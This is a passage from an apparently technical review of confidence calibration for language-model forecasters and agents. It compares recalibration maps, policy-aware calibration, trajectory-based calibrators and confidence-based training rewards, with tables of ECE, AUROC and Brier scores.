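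Results from other systems fit this explanation. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) collected single forecasts from several models on 1,614 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. The forecasts were overconfident, not hedged. Platt scaling, fitted to 1,917 earlier questions, cut Claude Sonnet 4's ECE from 0.104 to 0.034 and its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129, while its AUROC stayed at 0.723.

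A year after the original paper, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the √3 correction on single forecasts from a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search, using newer ForecastBench questions. The correction worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Alur co-wrote both papers, so this result did not come from critics of the correction. Averaging ten runs of the same forecaster improved the score to 0.1417, but the paper reports no test of the correction on that average, where it might still have helped.

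Stretching also makes contradictions larger. If a system gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite a 50% chance, the two add up to 120%, and the √3 correction raises that sum to 131%. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, the average squared error of such sums rose from 0.047 to 0.076.

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) found no statistically clear overall benefit from recalibrating a search agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, showed small gains. These were larger when the agent couldn't see the market price, probably because market prices are usually well calibrated already and leave less to correct.

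| Forecasts | Correction | Brier score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, average of ten runs | √3 | 0.114 → 0.108 |
| AIA Forecaster, average of ten runs | Learned from another benchmark | 0.114 → 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, single forecasts | Learned from earlier questions on the same sites | 0.146 → 0.129 |
| GPT-5.1 with search, single runs | √3 | 0.152 → 0.154 |
| Qwen3-32B, single forecasts on Kalshi | Learned from questions on other sites | 0.238 → 0.251 |

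Corrections fitted on one set of questions can make calibration worse on another, as the last row shows. Dai and colleagues fitted corrections on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, then applied them to 3,208 questions from a third site, Kalshi. For Qwen3-32B, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.111 to 0.079 on the original sites but raised it from 0.097 to 0.148 on Kalshi. Isotonic regression did almost as badly on Kalshi.

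This is likely because a fitted correction depends on how often events occurred in the fitting data. If only 20% of them occurred, the fitted constant *b* lowers forecasts. On a site where half of the events occur, the same constant makes calibrated forecasts too low. The √3 correction has no such constant and treats yes and no alike, but it can still push forecasts away from 50% when it should pull them closer.

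To overcome the limits of such maps, Dai and colleagues built a calibrator that also reads the question. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model on 7,824 resolved questions and people's forecasts for them. For Claude Sonnet 4, it lowered the ECE to 0.027 and raised the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742. On Kalshi, it reduced Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.059, whereas the simple maps had increased it.

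Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model to read the forecaster's reasoning on about seven related questions together and then revise the probabilities. This lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1375. Without the written reasoning, the improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the useful information was in the reasoning rather than the probabilities. However, the score of 0.1375 is not significantly better than the 0.1417 from averaging ten runs, which requires no training.

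### Taking account of how the system chose its answer

A correction for the final output adjusts all answers with the same confidence in the same way. This is a problem when a system picks the best of several answers or sends only some questions to a stronger model, because both steps change which questions end up with a given confidence. Zhuang and colleagues propose *policy-aware calibration*, which corrects the confidence using the information the system based its choice on.

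They start from a condition under which selection can do no harm. Let q be the confidence of an answer, and let T stand for all other information that determines whether the system returns it, such as the scores of its competitors. The condition is

Pr(correct | q, T) = q.

The answers returned with confidence q come from many different situations T, but in each situation a share q of them is correct. The overall share of correct answers is then also q, however often the selection rule picks answers from each situation. The system therefore stays calibrated under any selection rule that uses only q and T.

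In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, reporting 82% confidence for every high-scoring answer fails this condition, but basing the confidence on the number of high-scoring answers meets it.

Real systems can only approximate it, because the exact combination of 16 scores hardly ever occurs twice in a set of labelled examples. Zhuang and colleagues run the deployed selection rule on labelled questions and fit a correction to the answers it returns. For best-of-n sampling, a logistic regression takes four inputs:

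- the confidence of the returned answer;
- the average score of the candidates, which indicates how easy the question is;
- the number of candidates, n;
- the logarithm of n.

Isotonic regression then adjusts the result. For systems that reason only when uncertain, or that pass uncertain questions to a larger model, the method groups questions by their initial confidence and fits a separate isotonic map to each group.

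Across 184 settings, the gap between average confidence and accuracy had ranged from −11.7 to +20.5 percentage points with ordinary calibration. Policy-aware calibration reduced the range to between −2.7 and +2.1 points. These are the main tests, with positive figures for overconfidence:

| System | Gap with ordinary calibration | Gap with policy-aware calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 to 32 answers | +0.8 to +14.6 | −1.2 to +0.3 |
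| Reasoning only when uncertain | up to +16 | −1.5 to +2.1 |
| Small model passing questions to a larger one | +2.3 to +8.4 | −0.6 to +0.5 |
| Selection followed by reasoning | +2.1 to +7.3 | −1.4 to +0.7 |
| System Switch, built by another developer | −10.7 to +18.1 | −7.4 to +4.4 |

The correction worked least well on System Switch, the one system that Zhuang and colleagues did not run themselves and do not count among the 184 settings. Even there, it reduced the average size of the gap from 8.3 to 2.1 points. All these figures are averages, so opposite errors can cancel out.

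Zhuang and colleagues fitted the best-of-n correction with 1, 4 and 16 candidates, and it also held for other pool sizes up to 32. Because the regression includes n, a developer who changes the number of samples within that range may not need new labels. New kinds of question are harder to correct for. When the researchers applied corrections fitted on one mix of questions to datasets outside that mix, up to 6.1 points of overconfidence remained.

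If a system uses confidence scores only to decide which answers to accept without human review, a developer can certify a threshold instead of correcting every score. Zhuang and colleagues start from the strictest threshold and relax it as long as labelled examples show, with 95% statistical confidence, that the error rate is below the target.

With the best of 16 answers, thresholds certified on single answers missed a 5% target in 44 of the 67 combinations of answering model and verifier, while thresholds certified on the selected answers missed it in none. With the best of 32 answers on new datasets, the error rates of the three StartLux verifiers fell from 7.6–10.1% to 3.5–4.3%.

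A certified threshold may accept almost nothing, as in Balaji's experiment. In the earlier test on difficult decisions in Chinese, it accepted no reasoned answers. Discrimination determines whether enough answers remain to be useful. At a 5% target, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter AutoThink models could return about half of their answers without review, but the 4-billion-parameter model could return only 2%, because too many of its most confident immediate answers were wrong. Accepting only its reasoned answers raised the share to 23%.

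### Estimating confidence from the whole run

An agent leaves a long record behind, and its final confidence may ignore most of it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* introduces Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which discards the agent's own estimate and computes a new one from the token probabilities at every step. A program turns each run into 48 numbers, which belong to four families:

- how confidence changes from one step to the next;
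- how much it fluctuates within a step;
- what it was in the first and last steps;
- how long the run was, in steps and in words.

A logistic regression then combines the numbers into a probability of success. One version keeps all 48, and another drops those that contribute little. The method is simple because labelled runs are expensive. On one benchmark with 100 to 400 runs, it had lower error than neural networks that learned from the raw probabilities, and its results varied much less.

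The tests cover eight benchmarks and use agents that write and run Python code. This table gives ECE and AUROC for three of the benchmarks: SimpleQA, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Confidence | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
| Token probability of the last step, with temperature scaling | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
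| HTC, smaller version | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

HTC's clearest gain was on SimpleQA and GPQA, where it separated successful from failed runs considerably better than the agent did. Its large drop in ECE on HLE is less impressive, because AUROC there rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so HTC mostly learned that success on HLE is rare. Temperature scaling can't correct the confidence of an agent that nearly always fails, because it can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. Platt scaling could, but the main comparison doesn't include it.

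No single number predicted failure on every benchmark. Confidence in the first or last step was most often the best individual predictor, especially in GPQA's long chains of reasoning, while SimpleQA required a mixture of all kinds of predictors. Some of HTC's skill may also come from the final length of the run, which a monitor can't use while the agent is still working.

The HTC results also show how well calibrators transfer between tasks. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself, with an ECE of 0.070 against 0.082. On GPQA it did much worse than one trained on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.304 against 0.102. A calibrator trained on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro and tested on HLE had an ECE of 0.504, against 0.031 for one trained on HLE, but their AUROCs were practically equal at 0.645 and 0.644. The MMLU-Pro calibrator therefore ranked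 the runs as well as the HLE one, and only its estimate of how often agents succeed was wrong. If this pattern is general, a developer could reuse a calibrator on a new task and collect just enough labelled runs to correct its overall level.

The researchers also trained one calibrator on seven of the benchmarks and tested it on the eighth, GAIA. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a calibrator trained on GAIA, and they present this as a step towards a universal reliability layer for agents. But the GAIA-trained calibrator had the better AUROC, 0.686 against 0.647, and the better Brier score, 0.233 against 0.245. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, only slightly worse than that of the calibrator trained on the other seven benchmarks.

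HTC needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial models. It was also trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro marking which runs had succeeded. These labels matched those of human experts 90 to 95% of the time, so the calibrator partly learned to predict Gemini's mistakes.

### Training the model to report calibrated confidence

The remedies described so far leave the model unchanged, but training can change both how the model works and what it reports. NOVA, for example, trained models to assess retrieved passages. Xuan and colleagues found that search agents were highly confident in their wrong answers, then trained such agents by reinforcement learning with rewards that depend on confidence.

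One of their rewards is built on the Brier score. Let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence:

R = C − λ(q − C)².

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p − λ[(p − q)² + p(1 − p)],

by the same algebra as in the decomposition of the Brier score. It is highest at q = p, so the model does best by reporting the true probability, whatever the value of λ.

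The weight λ affects how well the model learns to answer. With λ = 1, an honest report earns p² on average. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns an average of 0.01, hardly more than the zero the model could get by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence, so training gives it little incentive to attempt hard questions. Xuan and colleagues also tested λ = 1/3, with which the same guess earns an average of 0.07 and every correct answer earns more than any wrong one.

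Their own design, the *margin-separated* reward, guarantees that gap with two separate weights:

- a correct answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²);
- a wrong answer earns −β₂q².

Even the least confident correct answer earns 1, and no wrong answer earns more than 0. But this reward doesn't always favour honest confidence. The average reward is

p(1 + β₁) − pβ₁(1 − q)² − (1 − p)β₂q².

Setting its slope with respect to q to zero gives pβ₁(1 − q) = (1 − p)β₂q, and hence the best report:

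q = β₁p ÷ (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)).

For any p between 0 and 1, the report that maximizes the reward equals p only if β₁ = β₂. Otherwise, it multiplies the true odds by β₁/β₂. If β₁ is twice β₂, the model maximizes its reward by stating 67% for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and 89% for one with an 80% chance. The reward therefore trains the model to be overconfident when β₁ is larger than β₂ and underconfident when it is smaller.

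With equal weights, the margin-separated reward is equivalent to the Brier-based reward up to a constant factor. If both weights are β, dividing by 1 + β gives C − λ(q − C)² with λ = β/(1 + β), so β = ½ reproduces λ = 1/3. A developer who wants both honest reports and a margin between right and wrong answers can therefore use the Brier-based reward with any λ below 1. Unequal weights give a different reward, but they sacrifice calibration.

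Xuan and colleagues trained three Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Compared with the baselines, training reduced ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%, while accuracy stayed competitive. The improvement carried over to factual questions from a different source, to live web search and to mathematics with code. Both figures are relative, and a 68% cut from the ECE of 0.528 they had measured for one search agent would still leave 0.17. One baseline was temperature scaling with T fixed at 1.5, which is weaker than a correction fitted to labelled data. The gain in AUROC is therefore better evidence for training, because no rescaling of the old confidences could have produced it.

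Zhuang and colleagues reward the reasoning rather than a stated number. A frozen copy of the model assigns probabilities to the answer options before and after a chain of thought. The reward is the improvement in a *proper score*, which is a score that honest probabilities maximise, minus a penalty for excessive length. A chain of thought that makes the model surer of a wrong answer therefore loses points. In controlled comparisons on an early version of the model, this method gave better calibration than rewarding correctness alone. The length penalty mainly trained the model to finish its reasoning, and did so even when the researchers replaced the rest of the reward with random noise.

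Forecasting models can be trained with rewards based on how events turn out. Dai and colleagues compared two open models trained this way with the Qwen3 models they were built on. OpenForecaster-8B was trained with rewards for accuracy and the Brier score. Future-as-a-label-32B was trained with a cross-entropy reward on 5,120 questions generated from news articles.

| Model | ECE, AUROC on Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE, AUROC on Kalshi |
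|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164, 0.633 | 0.116, 0.609 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.084, 0.663 | 0.093, 0.632 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111, 0.661 | 0.097, 0.651 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.046, 0.677 | 0.159, 0.638 |

On the first set of questions, both trained models were better calibrated than their originals and ranked events better. On Kalshi, one kept its advantage and the other fell behind its original. Eternis-Forecaster, the news-trained model in the temperature experiment, was still overconfident after training. Developers who train on real outcomes therefore still need to check calibration on the questions the system will face. The training can also take more effort than its benefits justify. On the first set, isotonic regression, which takes very little computation, gave the original Qwen3-32B an ECE of 0.040 and matched the trained model's Brier score of 0.137.

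### Choosing and maintaining a remedy

The remedies differ in what they require, and only some of them can improve the ranking of answers:

| Remedy | Labelled data | Access | Effect on discrimination | When to refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the final output | Final answers with known outcomes, or none for a borrowed constant | The final confidence | None | After any change to the system or its questions |
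| Policy-aware calibration | The same, plus the scores behind each choice | Verifier scores or first confidences | Can improve it by using the other scores | After a change of answering model, selection rule, routing or type of task |
| HTC | A few hundred complete runs | Token probabilities at every step | Improves it on similar tasks | When success rates or the type of task change |
| Training | Thousands of questions with checkable answers | The model's weights | Can improve it | When the developer replaces the model, or on unfamiliar questions |

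A company that rents its model through an API and sees only text can use the first remedy. If it also runs its own verifier, it can use the second. These may be enough when the system tends to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but its confidence is too high or too low overall. If correct and wrong answers receive much the same confidence, correcting the level makes average confidence match accuracy but does little to distinguish them, and the money is better spent on a more informative signal or on training.

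Remedies can be combined, but a developer should train the model and settle the scaffold before fitting the final correction, because that correction depends on the output of everything before it. An extra correction can make calibration worse. When Dai and colleagues applied Platt scaling to Future-as-a-label-32B, which was already well calibrated on the questions tested, its ECE rose from 0.046 to 0.061, although isotonic regression lowered it to 0.037. A developer can only find out whether a correction will help by testing it on fresh labelled examples.

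The supply of labels also limits how quickly anyone can notice that a correction is out of date. Among 400 answers given with 80% confidence, chance alone moves the share of correct ones by about two percentage points in either direction, so a fall to 70% would stand out but a fall to 78% could be chance. Forecasts about next year may have no labels for months.

Developers can spot some warning signs without labels. Yuan and colleagues point out that a developer can immediately check whether related forecasts are consistent, for example by asking for the probability of an event and of its opposite. If the two used to add up to about 100% and now add up to 120%, at least one forecast is wrong. Passing the check is only weak evidence of good calibration, because a system that answers 50% to every question also passes.
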